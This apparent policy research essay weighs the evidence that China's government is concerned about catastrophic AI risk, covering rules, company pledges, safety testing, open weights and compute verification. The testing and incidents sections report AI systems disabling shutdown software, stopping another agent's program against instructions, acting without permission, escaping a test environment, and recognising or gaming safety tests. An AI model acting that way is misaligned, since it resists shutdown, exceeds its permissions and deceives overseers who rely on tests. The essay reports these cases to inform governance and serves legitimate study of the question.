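| Can outsiders check it? | Yes for the texts and approved services, mostly no for refusals | The texts, but rarely whether firms follow them |
| How easily can Beijing reverse it? | Slowly for laws; regulators can relax their tests quietly | Very easily, by changing the next yearly version |

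The binding rules are a costly signal, but they are almost no evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. A likelihood ratio of 1.05 seems enough to account for the small chance that officials built the system with later uses in mind, and it would raise an estimate from 40% to 41%. The non-binding guidance addresses catastrophic risk much more directly, though it is a cheap signal. TC260 warned about loss of control early and has since added more detail and countermeasures, in documents that Chinese regulators and developers use. A ratio of about 1.3 for all three versions and the guidelines together would raise an estimate from 40% to 46%.

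That second figure partly overlaps with the official statements of 2026, because the same experts advise both TC260 and the leadership. The figure would rise if TC260 treated the dangers in its framework as it treats subversion, with compulsory test questions and a pass mark that a firm must reach before launch.

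## What Chinese developers and safety institutes do

Chinese law doesn't require developers to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its operators' control, so firms that run these tests do so voluntarily. The tests take staff and computing power, and publishing the results can embarrass a firm. Actions like these are therefore harder to fake than a speech, although many come from companies and laboratories rather than the leadership.

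### The industry's promises

In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and fourteen other Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments, the pledge that Singer and Colville interpreted so differently. The signatories promised to test their own models for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to make part of each company responsible for the security of its most advanced systems. Singer (2025) points out in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that some of the wording is identical to that of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which OpenAI, Anthropic and others had signed in Seoul seven months earlier.

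The Seoul text centres on red lines, which require a company to say which risks it would find intolerable and what it would do if a model reached them. The Chinese text puts less weight on red lines and more on protecting data and infrastructure, and it has a line on safeguards for open-source projects. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI. Without red lines, outsiders can't easily tell when a signatory has broken its commitments.

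Companies have done little to follow up. They renewed the Chinese pledge in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing. Three Chinese developers also signed the Seoul commitments: Zhipu (now Z.ai) at the summit, and 01.AI and MiniMax in early 2025. AI Frontiers found that none of the three had fulfilled them, though compliance was uneven elsewhere too.

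### What firms publish about their models

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety-test results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results out by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The developers may have tested many more in private. The count also gives every release equal weight, so a developer that reported on its flagship but skipped ten smaller versions would have a low publication rate.

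The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, offers a better comparison with American firms. It uses evidence gathered up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling very advanced systems. Seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi, gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the six areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

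| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |

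The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the five American ones 1.78. But the gap between the best and worst American companies is wider than the gap between those averages, and a French company, Mistral, came last with 0.33. The leading American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came near a red line.

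Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, a category that includes refusing harmful requests, watermarking and privacy. Chinese regulators already set requirements for all of these. The two companies failed on risk assessment, where the reviewers looked for tests of dangerous capabilities that Chinese rules don't require. This pattern suggests that the firms do what regulators ask and not much more. The reviewers agreed, and one called leaving existential safety to government guidance "complete passivity". *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar impression from Shanghai's AI conference, that Chinese frontier labs treat safety as a compliance duty rather than a research priority.

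The index relies mostly on public material, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing looks much like one that doesn't test. The institute sent every company a questionnaire to fill such gaps. Z.ai answered, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. To judge the Chinese firms fairly, the institute also gave reviewers a summary of China's rules, since a firm that reports to a regulator may see less need to report to the public.

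### Who else tests Chinese models

Some of the most relevant testing in China happens outside the companies. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks and an assessment based on it. According to the newsletter Import AI, the study runs to about 100 pages, covers some 20 Chinese and Western models, and reaches findings much like those of Western researchers. The laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Until then, according to AI Frontiers, Chinese evaluators had done little work on models that deceive people strategically or help to spread weapons of mass destruction.

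Knowing whether a model would deceive its overseers doesn't help censors, so this work lacks the censorship motive behind the CAC's question banks. Scientific prestige is still a motive, and the laboratory can't stop a company from releasing a model that does badly on its tests.

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tests models too. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but it has left most of the companies' names out of the results. Anonymity probably makes firms more willing to take part, but it also means a bad result does a firm little harm, because customers can't tell whose model to avoid.

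In *Abandoned?*, ChinAI had earlier checked whether three Chinese safety benchmarks were still being updated after launch, and judged that CAICT's was updated most regularly. Such upkeep is an instalment cost in Quek's sense, and a benchmark built only for publicity would be easy to neglect. The government's newer plans are less clearly about catastrophe. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had begun building a benchmark for concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

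In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members are from Tsinghua University, published 34 evaluations of a new DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, as agents would use it. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, gives the main results. The model behaved better than earlier versions in several scenarios, including ones involving blackmail. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2%. In another task, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

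Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. Its report shows that a Chinese group can publicly criticise one of the country's most admired companies over loss-of-control risks, which is evidence that officials tolerate such criticism. The report doesn't show that DeepSeek was willing to be tested, because anyone can run tests through its public interface.

Good results from any of these tests should be discounted somewhat. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing that they were being tested to noticing nearly as often as American models.

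### When a Chinese model misbehaves

In August 2026, a Chinese frontier model got past the limits of a British test environment. Incidents like this let outsiders compare what a government says about loss of control with how it treats a company whose model shows signs of it.

Chinese official bodies have responded to such incidents with advice to the whole industry. TC260 added escapes from isolation to its framework in September, and CAICT tried to reproduce recent cases. Both steps are useful, but neither hurts any particular firm. An order that made one leading developer retest or withdraw a model would be much better evidence of concern, because Beijing would be accepting lower sales for that developer and a weaker position in the AI race. The Straits Times notes that Chinese standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties, which leaves the choice to the developer.

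Companies' responses have varied. After one of Alibaba's agents took actions without permission, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said the company had "properly addressed" the incident. They also found Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", Thorbecke reports. The warning could put off DeepSeek's own customers, though it concerns agents in general.

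Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worried American companies. He said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, though he also acknowledged a need for balance. If other Chinese executives think this way, their companies may lack frontier testing because they believe the danger is still some way off, and that could change quickly. By December, Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thought China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

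### The China AI Safety and Development Association

CnAISDA is the Chinese body that looks most like a government safety institute. It launched at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists its eight members: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry. DigiChina found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a government office, although the state supervises all its members.

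MIRI's hopeful memo calls CnAISDA "China's own AI safety institute" and points to its leaders' warnings about superhuman AI, but there are good reasons to doubt that description. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that, as of June 2025, CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own and used Tsinghua's address and telephone number. The British institute, by contrast, began with £50 million a year (about $68 million) and has more than 100 full-time staff, who test models before and after release. CnAISDA's website existed only in English, and its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first.

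These details suggest that the association is a label for foreign audiences. But its founders had spent years trying to create a Chinese institute, and several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had competed for the role. Forming a network also spared the government from choosing among them, and Canada and France have used similar structures. Some members do serious testing, which they would probably do without the association, so the association itself may exist mostly in name.

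In its first months it held panels with foreign experts at the 2025 Shanghai conference and added its name to the renewed company pledge. The document it presented in Paris was bolder, calling for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten human existence and for the means to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". A British-style institute with the power to test Chinese models against such thresholds would be a far stronger signal than the document.

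The Chinese government could afford a safety institute like Britain's. By January 2025 it had announced an $8.2 billion AI investment fund, and one year of the British institute's original budget would be less than 1% of that. A government unconcerned about AI risk might spend such a small sum for prestige, so the institute's power over Chinese developers would matter more than its budget as a signal of concern.

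Spending is also hard to interpret because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers raised Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades slightly because both have dedicated safety teams. But a team that mostly screened out banned political content would appear in the same line of a company's accounts as one that studied deception by AI models. The most useful figure would be what the state and the companies spend on catastrophic risks alone, including the salaries and computing time that institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory already devote to them.

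### Weights that nobody can recall

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and change a model. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published, so a government worried about misuse has a reason to limit their release, but the Chinese government has so far supported releasing them.

CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. It found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. GLM-5.2 was better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting attempts to trick it. CAISI also warned that people can get around an open model's safeguards by running the model themselves. CAISI works for a rival government, but TC260 has given the same warning.

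The Chinese case for open models rests partly on safety. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who has spoken for CnAISDA, ended her announcement of the association in an English-language newspaper by disagreeing with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI scientist who had warned against open release. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Her argument is stronger for hidden flaws in a model than for pathogens, because inspectors who find that an open model gives good advice on making pathogens can't withdraw that advice.

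Developers also say that open models help defenders, who can adapt them to their own needs. The best example is Hugging Face's response to a break-in in July 2026. The company used GLM-5.2 to analyse what OpenAI's escaped agents had done, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. The loose safeguards that worried CAISI may have been part of the reason it chose the model.

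The other reasons are commercial. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues trace the rise of open models in China to late 2022, when the US government restricted exports of advanced chips and OpenAI released ChatGPT within about a month of each other. Chinese laboratories were suddenly behind and short of hardware. Free weights let Chinese firms and foreign customers adopt a model quickly and run it on their own computers, which spreads AI through the economy and wins users the developer couldn't otherwise serve.

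Beijing's support for open release reveals more about its level of concern when the models are more capable. In a hypothetical case, open release is worth 5 to the government in growth and influence. If a concerned government puts the expected harm from a model at 3 and an unconcerned one puts it at 1, both allow the release. With a more dangerous model, the two might put the harm at 9 and 3, and only the unconcerned government would allow it. Early Chinese open models were probably like the less dangerous model, so permission to release them revealed almost nothing. As Chinese models approach the frontier, continued permission becomes stronger evidence that the government is not concerned about misuse.

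Allowing open-weight releases is weaker evidence about loss of control. A government that mainly feared a model with hidden goals might welcome more people inspecting it. And once similar weights are in circulation, blocking one more release protects nobody, so even a worried government may see no point in doing so until a clearly more dangerous model comes along.

One report suggests that the policy could change. In July 2026, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported that Beijing was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. Five days before that report, Xi had reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI in Shanghai. The controls were only under consideration, and they look more like an effort to keep valuable technology from rivals than to keep weapons from terrorists, since terrorists have little use for chip designs. A rule that applied only to models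 that had failed a test for biological or cyber risks would be easier to interpret as a sign of concern about catastrophic risk.

### Reading the state through its firms

Anthropic's C+ and xAI's F are poor evidence of what the White House fears. Chinese firms are closer to their government, so it is more reasonable to infer Beijing's concerns from their grades, but the inference still needs care.

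CAICT announced the 2024 commitments, and the industry alliance that organised them takes guidance from CAICT's parent ministry. Singer notes that recommendations and a pledge from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The new commitments may also be a precursor to regulation. But signing was evidently not mandatory, since DeepSeek stayed out of the second round even though its founder had met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang.

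A firm's good conduct is weak evidence of what the state wants, because the firm may have foreign customers to reassure or scientists who care about safety. Conduct is better evidence when officials know about it, could easily stop it and choose to allow it. Open release meets these conditions, since the developers are prominent and depend on the CAC's approval for their services in China. The lack of published frontier tests meets them less well, because regulators who wanted to demand such tests would first need methods that CAICT's own experts consider immature.

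| Test | Companies' pledges and disclosures | State-linked testing and CnAISDA | Permission to publish weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cost? | Little for the pledges; embarrassment for firms that publish bad results | Staff and computing time, but no delay for developers | Nothing now; limits would cost growth and influence |
| Does the cost differ by type? | Barely, since the firms pay | Somewhat, because a concerned government values the results more | Yes; the risk of misuse weighs more on a concerned government |
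| What other motives explain it? | Foreign customers, pressure from the ministry | Scientific prestige, a seat at foreign meetings | Diffusion, market share, defence, chip shortages |
| Can outsiders check it? | Published results, but not private tests | Published studies, though CAICT hides most names | Yes, anyone can download the weights |
| How easily can Beijing reverse it? | Easily | Easily, by cutting funds | It can stop new releases but can't recall old ones |
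| Suggested likelihood ratio | 1.0 | 1.15 | 0.82 |

The pledges are slight evidence of concern and the thin disclosure is slight evidence against it, so they cancel out in the first column. The testing would raise an estimate of 40% to about 43%, mostly because of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's work on dangers that censors have no reason to study. The ratio for open weights is based on a 0.75 probability that a concerned government would still allow their release and a 0.92 probability that an unconcerned one would. On its own, it would lower the 40% estimate to about 35%. Together, the three ratios lower it to about 39%. The ratio for open weights is the least stable because it should fall with each more capable model that Beijing lets a developer release openly.

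## Actions costly enough to show concern

As far as outsiders know, Beijing has not yet made a sacrifice over catastrophic AI risk that an unconcerned government would clearly have refused. It could do so, for example, by stopping a dangerous frontier model, licensing models by capability, keeping a dangerous model's weights private, disclosing a serious incident, admitting foreign evaluators, opening large computing clusters to inspection, or accepting limits on military AI that others can verify.

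### When a delayed release would be convincing

Suppose a Chinese developer has finished a model and announced a release date. The CAC orders it to wait six months and publishes tests in which the model gave useful help with making a pathogen. The developer loses customers, and the state loses economic growth and some of its competitiveness with American companies. Say those losses total 7, and the embarrassment of publishing the tests adds another 2. The delay also makes a catastrophe less likely, which is worth 6 to a concerned government and 1 to an unconcerned one. As in the earlier examples, looking concerned is worth 5 to either government.

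| | Model is ready | Model is six months late anyway | Withholding it also keeps an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales, growth and position | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Embarrassment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety benefit if concerned | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Safety benefit if unconcerned | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Value of the advantage | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Net cost if concerned | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Net cost if unconcerned | 8 | 2 | 4 |
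| Who gives the order | Only a concerned government | Both types | Both types |

If a model is ready for release, only a concerned government would order it withheld. If the model would have been six months late anyway, the order loses no sales and prevents no harm, so a concerned or unconcerned government would accept some embarrassment to look responsible. Both would also give the order if the state wanted to reserve the model for its own hackers or keep it from foreign competitors.

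An order may also cause only part of a model's delay. If the losses and benefits build up evenly over time, an order that adds x months to the delay has a net cost of 2 + x/6 for a concerned government and 2 + x for an unconcerned one. The order distinguishes the two kinds of government if it adds more than 3 months and no more than 18.

Some Chinese models are already late. Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a flagship model with about 3 trillion parameters, according to a Reuters report summarised by the Taiwanese site Yam News. This was partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. New American limits on Chinese use of overseas data centres could push the release into 2027. Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K4, may slip to the middle of that year. If Beijing now announced that it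 was holding back either model for safety, the announcement would deserve little credit unless there was evidence that the model was ready, perhaps from customers who were already testing it.

China might also restrict AI exports to keep an advantage. In October, it proposed export controls on foundation models, AI agents, chip design and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft treats handing over a technology differently from letting foreigners use it as a service. If regulators withheld a model only from foreigners, they might just be protecting Chinese technology.

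The nearest precedent is from the United States, where OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to selected customers in June 2026 at the Trump administration's request, as *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* (2026) reports. The Commerce Department had also effectively banned Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model for two weeks before allowing a limited release. Both cases concerned hacking, which a government may restrict simply to protect its own networks. A Chinese order over pathogens or loss of control would be harder to explain that way. The CAC could make such an order checkable without publishing dangerous answers by releasing the scores and letting a few foreign laboratories rerun the tests.

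### Licences and private weights

A licensing rule would require developers to get permission before releasing, or even training, a model whose abilities passed a set threshold. It would burden the leading developers most, and officials would sometimes have to refuse a company that the state wants to succeed. An unconcerned government would have little use for such a rule, because the CAC can already block chatbots that fail its content tests. But officials might also want licences to control powerful firms or favour well-connected ones.

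Outsiders could read the rule but might never hear about a refusal, and licensing shows little concern if every applicant is approved. The draft export controls may be a better precedent than the more obvious one, China's existing registration system, because they single out top-ranked models. This suggests that Chinese officials can write rules based on capability when they want to.

If the Chinese government ordered a developer to keep a dangerous model's weights private, the developer would lose users and the government would lose influence. A government unconcerned about the danger would rather avoid those losses. The main alternative explanation for such an order is commercial, since a developer can charge more easily for a model that customers can't download.

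DeepSeek has come closest to doing this, with a policy it published on 3 December 2026. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Standard procedures |
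| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without external filters and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

The tests without filters matter because the filters on DeepSeek's website are not included with the weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that a high score in one risk area is enough to trigger the stricter conditions.

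However, the tiers compare a model with its rivals and don't measure how dangerous it is. If the leading American models could all help a novice make a pathogen, a DeepSeek model that was almost as capable of this would be L2. If another developer then published the weights of an equally dangerous model, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall to L1. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its full analyses, so outsiders can see that weights haven't been released but may not learn why.

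This is a company's policy, and nobody knows yet whether DeepSeek will follow it when doing so would hurt the company. Shen (2026) reported in July, in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, that analysts thought regulation might be about to change. A month later, Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. A state order that applied DeepSeek's L3 conditions to every developer would be much stronger evidence of concern among the leadership.

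### Incidents and foreign evaluators

Disclosing a serious AI incident that Washington might have missed would hurt a developer's sales and China's bargaining position, so an unconcerned government would probably stay silent. Foreigners could check a report against the developer's logs or the victim's records. The nearest precedent is the 1986 nuclear accident convention, which China has joined. Governments adopted it after Chernobyl, which the Soviet Union acknowledged only after Swedish instruments detected the radiation. An AI that misbehaves inside a laboratory may leave no evidence that other countries could detect.

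Foreign evaluators can download and test China's open-weight models without an invitation. Giving them access would reveal more if it covered unreleased models and the agents that developers use internally. Doing so would put developers' trade secrets at risk, and the Party would have to tolerate foreigners writing reports about China's leading companies. A government that cared only about its image could get most of the benefit from a joint workshop, although it might admit evaluators to win customers who wanted a foreign certificate.

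Evaluators would see the evidence for themselves, but only for the models they were shown. China already admits international inspectors to some of its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments have accepted routine visits more readily than surprise ones. The convention also allows "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place. Dong argues that AI verification should be continuous, independent and jointly designed. Beijing might therefore accept evaluators more readily if Chinese scientists had helped write the tests.

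### Making computing power visible

Computing power is easier to check than software because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and need heavy cooling. A register of these chips kept only by Chinese officials would be easy to set up and useful for planning, so it would be weak evidence of concern. China would give up far more by letting foreigners check the register. They would learn how far behind China was and how many restricted American chips its companies had obtained, which might help Washington find the smugglers. An unconcerned government would be unlikely to accept that unless it hoped to inspect American clusters in return or to get looser chip controls.

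*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into watching declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones.

Inspectors would count the declared chips in each data centre and install tamper-proof cameras. Meters on the power supply and network would help show whether the chips were working together on one large training run. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether they got the same result. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for switching the chips off and verifying that they stay off. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear sites, already supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance.

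New AI chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces nearly all of the most advanced ones, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. But China also makes some of its own, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

Satellite monitoring can miss hidden chips. A data centre with about 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can spot its cooling equipment. One automated method found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment of a 1,000-chip data centre looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If a government hides its facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undetected clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

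The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. Most of these may be in ordinary data centres, but if each were as powerful as an H100, they could fill 112 clusters of 10,000 chips.

How much this matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit on training compute. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 10,000 would take about three days to reach 10²⁴, a month to reach 10²⁵, and almost eight years to reach 10²⁷. Satellites could therefore help enforce a high limit, but enforcing a low one would also require informants and purchase records.

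The strict limit may be the one that matters in the long run, because developers keep finding ways to train models with dangerous abilities using less computing power. They are also learning to train one model across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this could make even small clusters useful for large runs. Koopmanschap and Barten did not study how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after they caught a violation.

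### Inspectable limits on military AI

The burden of military limits on AI would fall on the army. It might have to give up weapons that choose their own targets, or keep AI out of missile warning, and let foreigners inspect systems it would rather keep secret. An army preparing to fight the United States would resist such limits and inspections unless its leaders saw a serious danger. Even without that concern, the leaders might agree in order to restrain American forces or to tighten the Party's control over their own.

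Inspectors could count drones, but the army could change the software after they left. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons with built-in restrictions that make them usable only for defence. Proving that a weapon will fire only after an enemy attacks is very hard, because the weapon has to detect whether an attack has happened. A geographical limit is simpler, since it depends only on the weapon's location. The INF Treaty's inspectors are the nearest precedent, but they only had to count missiles. Like the Lima statement, such limits would reveal little about Beijing's view of frontier models.

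### What carries over from a study of American restraint

Patell and Guest wrote about a different fear, that rivals might attack the United States before it gained AI powerful enough to impose its will on every other country indefinitely. They asked how Washington could reassure those rivals.

They find problems with each kind of costly signal. A public promise may not bind a country that no longer needs its reputation. Instalment costs fail for the same reason as sunk costs, because an aggressive United States would incur them too. Reducible costs are more promising. For example, the United States could house some of its chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States broke its word. But a penalty that looks huge today might be trivial to a country made rich by AI.

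Two problems affect every signal. A country's behaviour while others can constrain it may not predict what it will do once they can't, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A government's type can also change, perhaps because of the power it gains, which is the type shift problem.

In their basic model of public promises, no size of penalty for breaking a promise would lead only a restrained America to make it. Suppose an aggressive America would gain 10 by dominating its rivals. If the penalty were 12, both an aggressive and a restrained America would make the promise and keep it. If it were 8, both would still make the promise, but the aggressive one would later break it. A large enough penalty protects the rivals, but they still cannot tell which kind of America they face.

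That result applies to China too. An enforceable AI agreement could restrain Beijing even if it were unconcerned, without revealing whether it was. Both obstacles also apply, since China might keep a promise only while it is behind, or only while Xi is in charge.

The argument against sunk costs as signals is weaker for China. Patell and Guest have in mind spending that gains nothing except trust. Delaying a dangerous model also improves safety, which a concerned government values more than an unconcerned one does, so a delay can distinguish the two where burning money could not.

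Several of their proposals rely on American institutions. They suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes and secret weapons programmes, but China has no legislature that could stop Xi from pursuing either. China could more easily appoint officials known for their caution, although a later leader could replace them.

If China placed chips abroad, a host country could cut off access to them. Moonshot already prefers to rent computing power overseas, but it does so because it can't get enough chips at home, not as a promise of restraint. Voluntarily moving chips out of China, however, would be a sacrifice because the country is short of them.

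Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who are merely uncertain, because a modest increase in confidence may be enough to prevent an attack. Similarly, Washington might not need proof that Beijing fears a catastrophe before risking a small agreement.

### Why a worried government might do none of this

Most of these actions would expose weakness. A register of computing clusters would show Washington how well its chip controls were working, and an incident report would suggest that Chinese developers had poor control of their models. CSET warns that transparency for the sake of signalling can conflict with security. A concerned government might also want to hide from its rivals which failures its laboratories couldn't prevent.

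Fear of exploitation is a second reason, since American companies might carry on while China fell further behind.

Beijing may also doubt that Washington would believe the signal. In the delay example, looking concerned was worth 5, and delay had a net cost of 3 for a concerned government. If Beijing thought there was a 50% chance that Washington would believe it, the expected benefit would fall to 2.5, which is less than the net cost, so even a concerned government would release the model.

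Weak control over firms could also keep Beijing from acting. It tightly controls chatbots offered to the Chinese public, but its rules exempt internal research, and some developers train their models abroad. A developer that expected a ban on open weights might publish its weights a week before the ban. Beijing might prefer no rule to one that a famous company openly gets around.

### Small steps and the reward for gestures

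In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for enemies to escape this kind of deadlock. One side announces a small concession without bargaining over it first, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond in its own way. It keeps enough strength to defend itself. If the other side responds, the next step can be larger. Osgood called this graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

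President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Ten days later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. But negotiators had already been working on a test ban for years, so it is hard to say how much Kennedy's step contributed. The United States also gave up fairly little, because it had finished a large series of tests the year before.

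Beijing could announce a date for publishing repeatable shutdown tests of one leading Chinese model, including the failures. If an American developer did the same, Beijing could let foreign scientists test one unreleased model, and later let them check one computing cluster. Each step would expose only a little weakness, and Beijing could stop if Washington exploited it. A series of steps would also help with the type shift problem by producing new evidence as leaders changed.

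The main objection is that this rewards gestures. Suppose an unconcerned government loses 1 unit from each of the first three steps and gains a concession worth 2 in return. It plans from the start to take all three, for a net gain of 3, and to refuse the costly fourth. An observer who gave each step a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and treated the steps as independent would still raise the probability that the government is concerned from 40% to about 54%.

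The objection is a good reason to keep the early rewards small and easy to withdraw. Washington could respond to a published test by publishing one of its own, and loosen chip controls only in return for something an unconcerned government would refuse to do. The early steps would then be worth taking mainly because they make larger ones possible. Gorbachev's troop cuts persuaded people partly because they were too large to be merely symbolic.

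### Which actions to hope for and which to request

The next table gives rough judgements of how likely each action is within two years. The probability that a concerned government would take an action is used as a measure of its feasibility. Each row assumes a demanding version of the action, such as delaying a model that was ready for release or requiring a licence that regulators sometimes refuse.

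| Action | Probability if concerned | Probability if unconcerned | Likelihood ratio | Estimate if it happens, starting from 0.40 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a frontier model on published grounds | 0.20 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.77 | 16 |
| Foreign checks on large clusters | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.73 | 3 |
| Disclosing an incident Washington might have missed | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.67 | 10 |
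| Admitting foreign evaluators to unreleased models | 0.09 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Ordering a developer to keep dangerous weights private | 0.30 | 0.12 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 18 |
| Licences with capability thresholds | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.57 | 20 |
| Inspectable limits on military AI | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.57 | 1 |

A delayed release would be the most convincing sign of concern, followed by foreign checks on clusters. But the checks are so unlikely that an observer would learn very little by waiting for them. Before anyone knows what Beijing will do, the average change in the estimate is proportional to the gap in the last column. Licences have the largest gap, followed by private weights and a delayed release. These three also need no foreign inspectors on Chinese soil, so Washington could sensibly encourage them now. Incident reports come next, and the two governments have already agreed to set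 up a channel for them.

If none of the seven actions happened in two years, that would be evidence against concern, and lowering the estimate from 0.40 to about 0.30 seems fair. The estimate would fall to about 0.21 if the actions were independent, but a government that keeps quiet out of secrecy or distrust would probably avoid most of them for the same reason.
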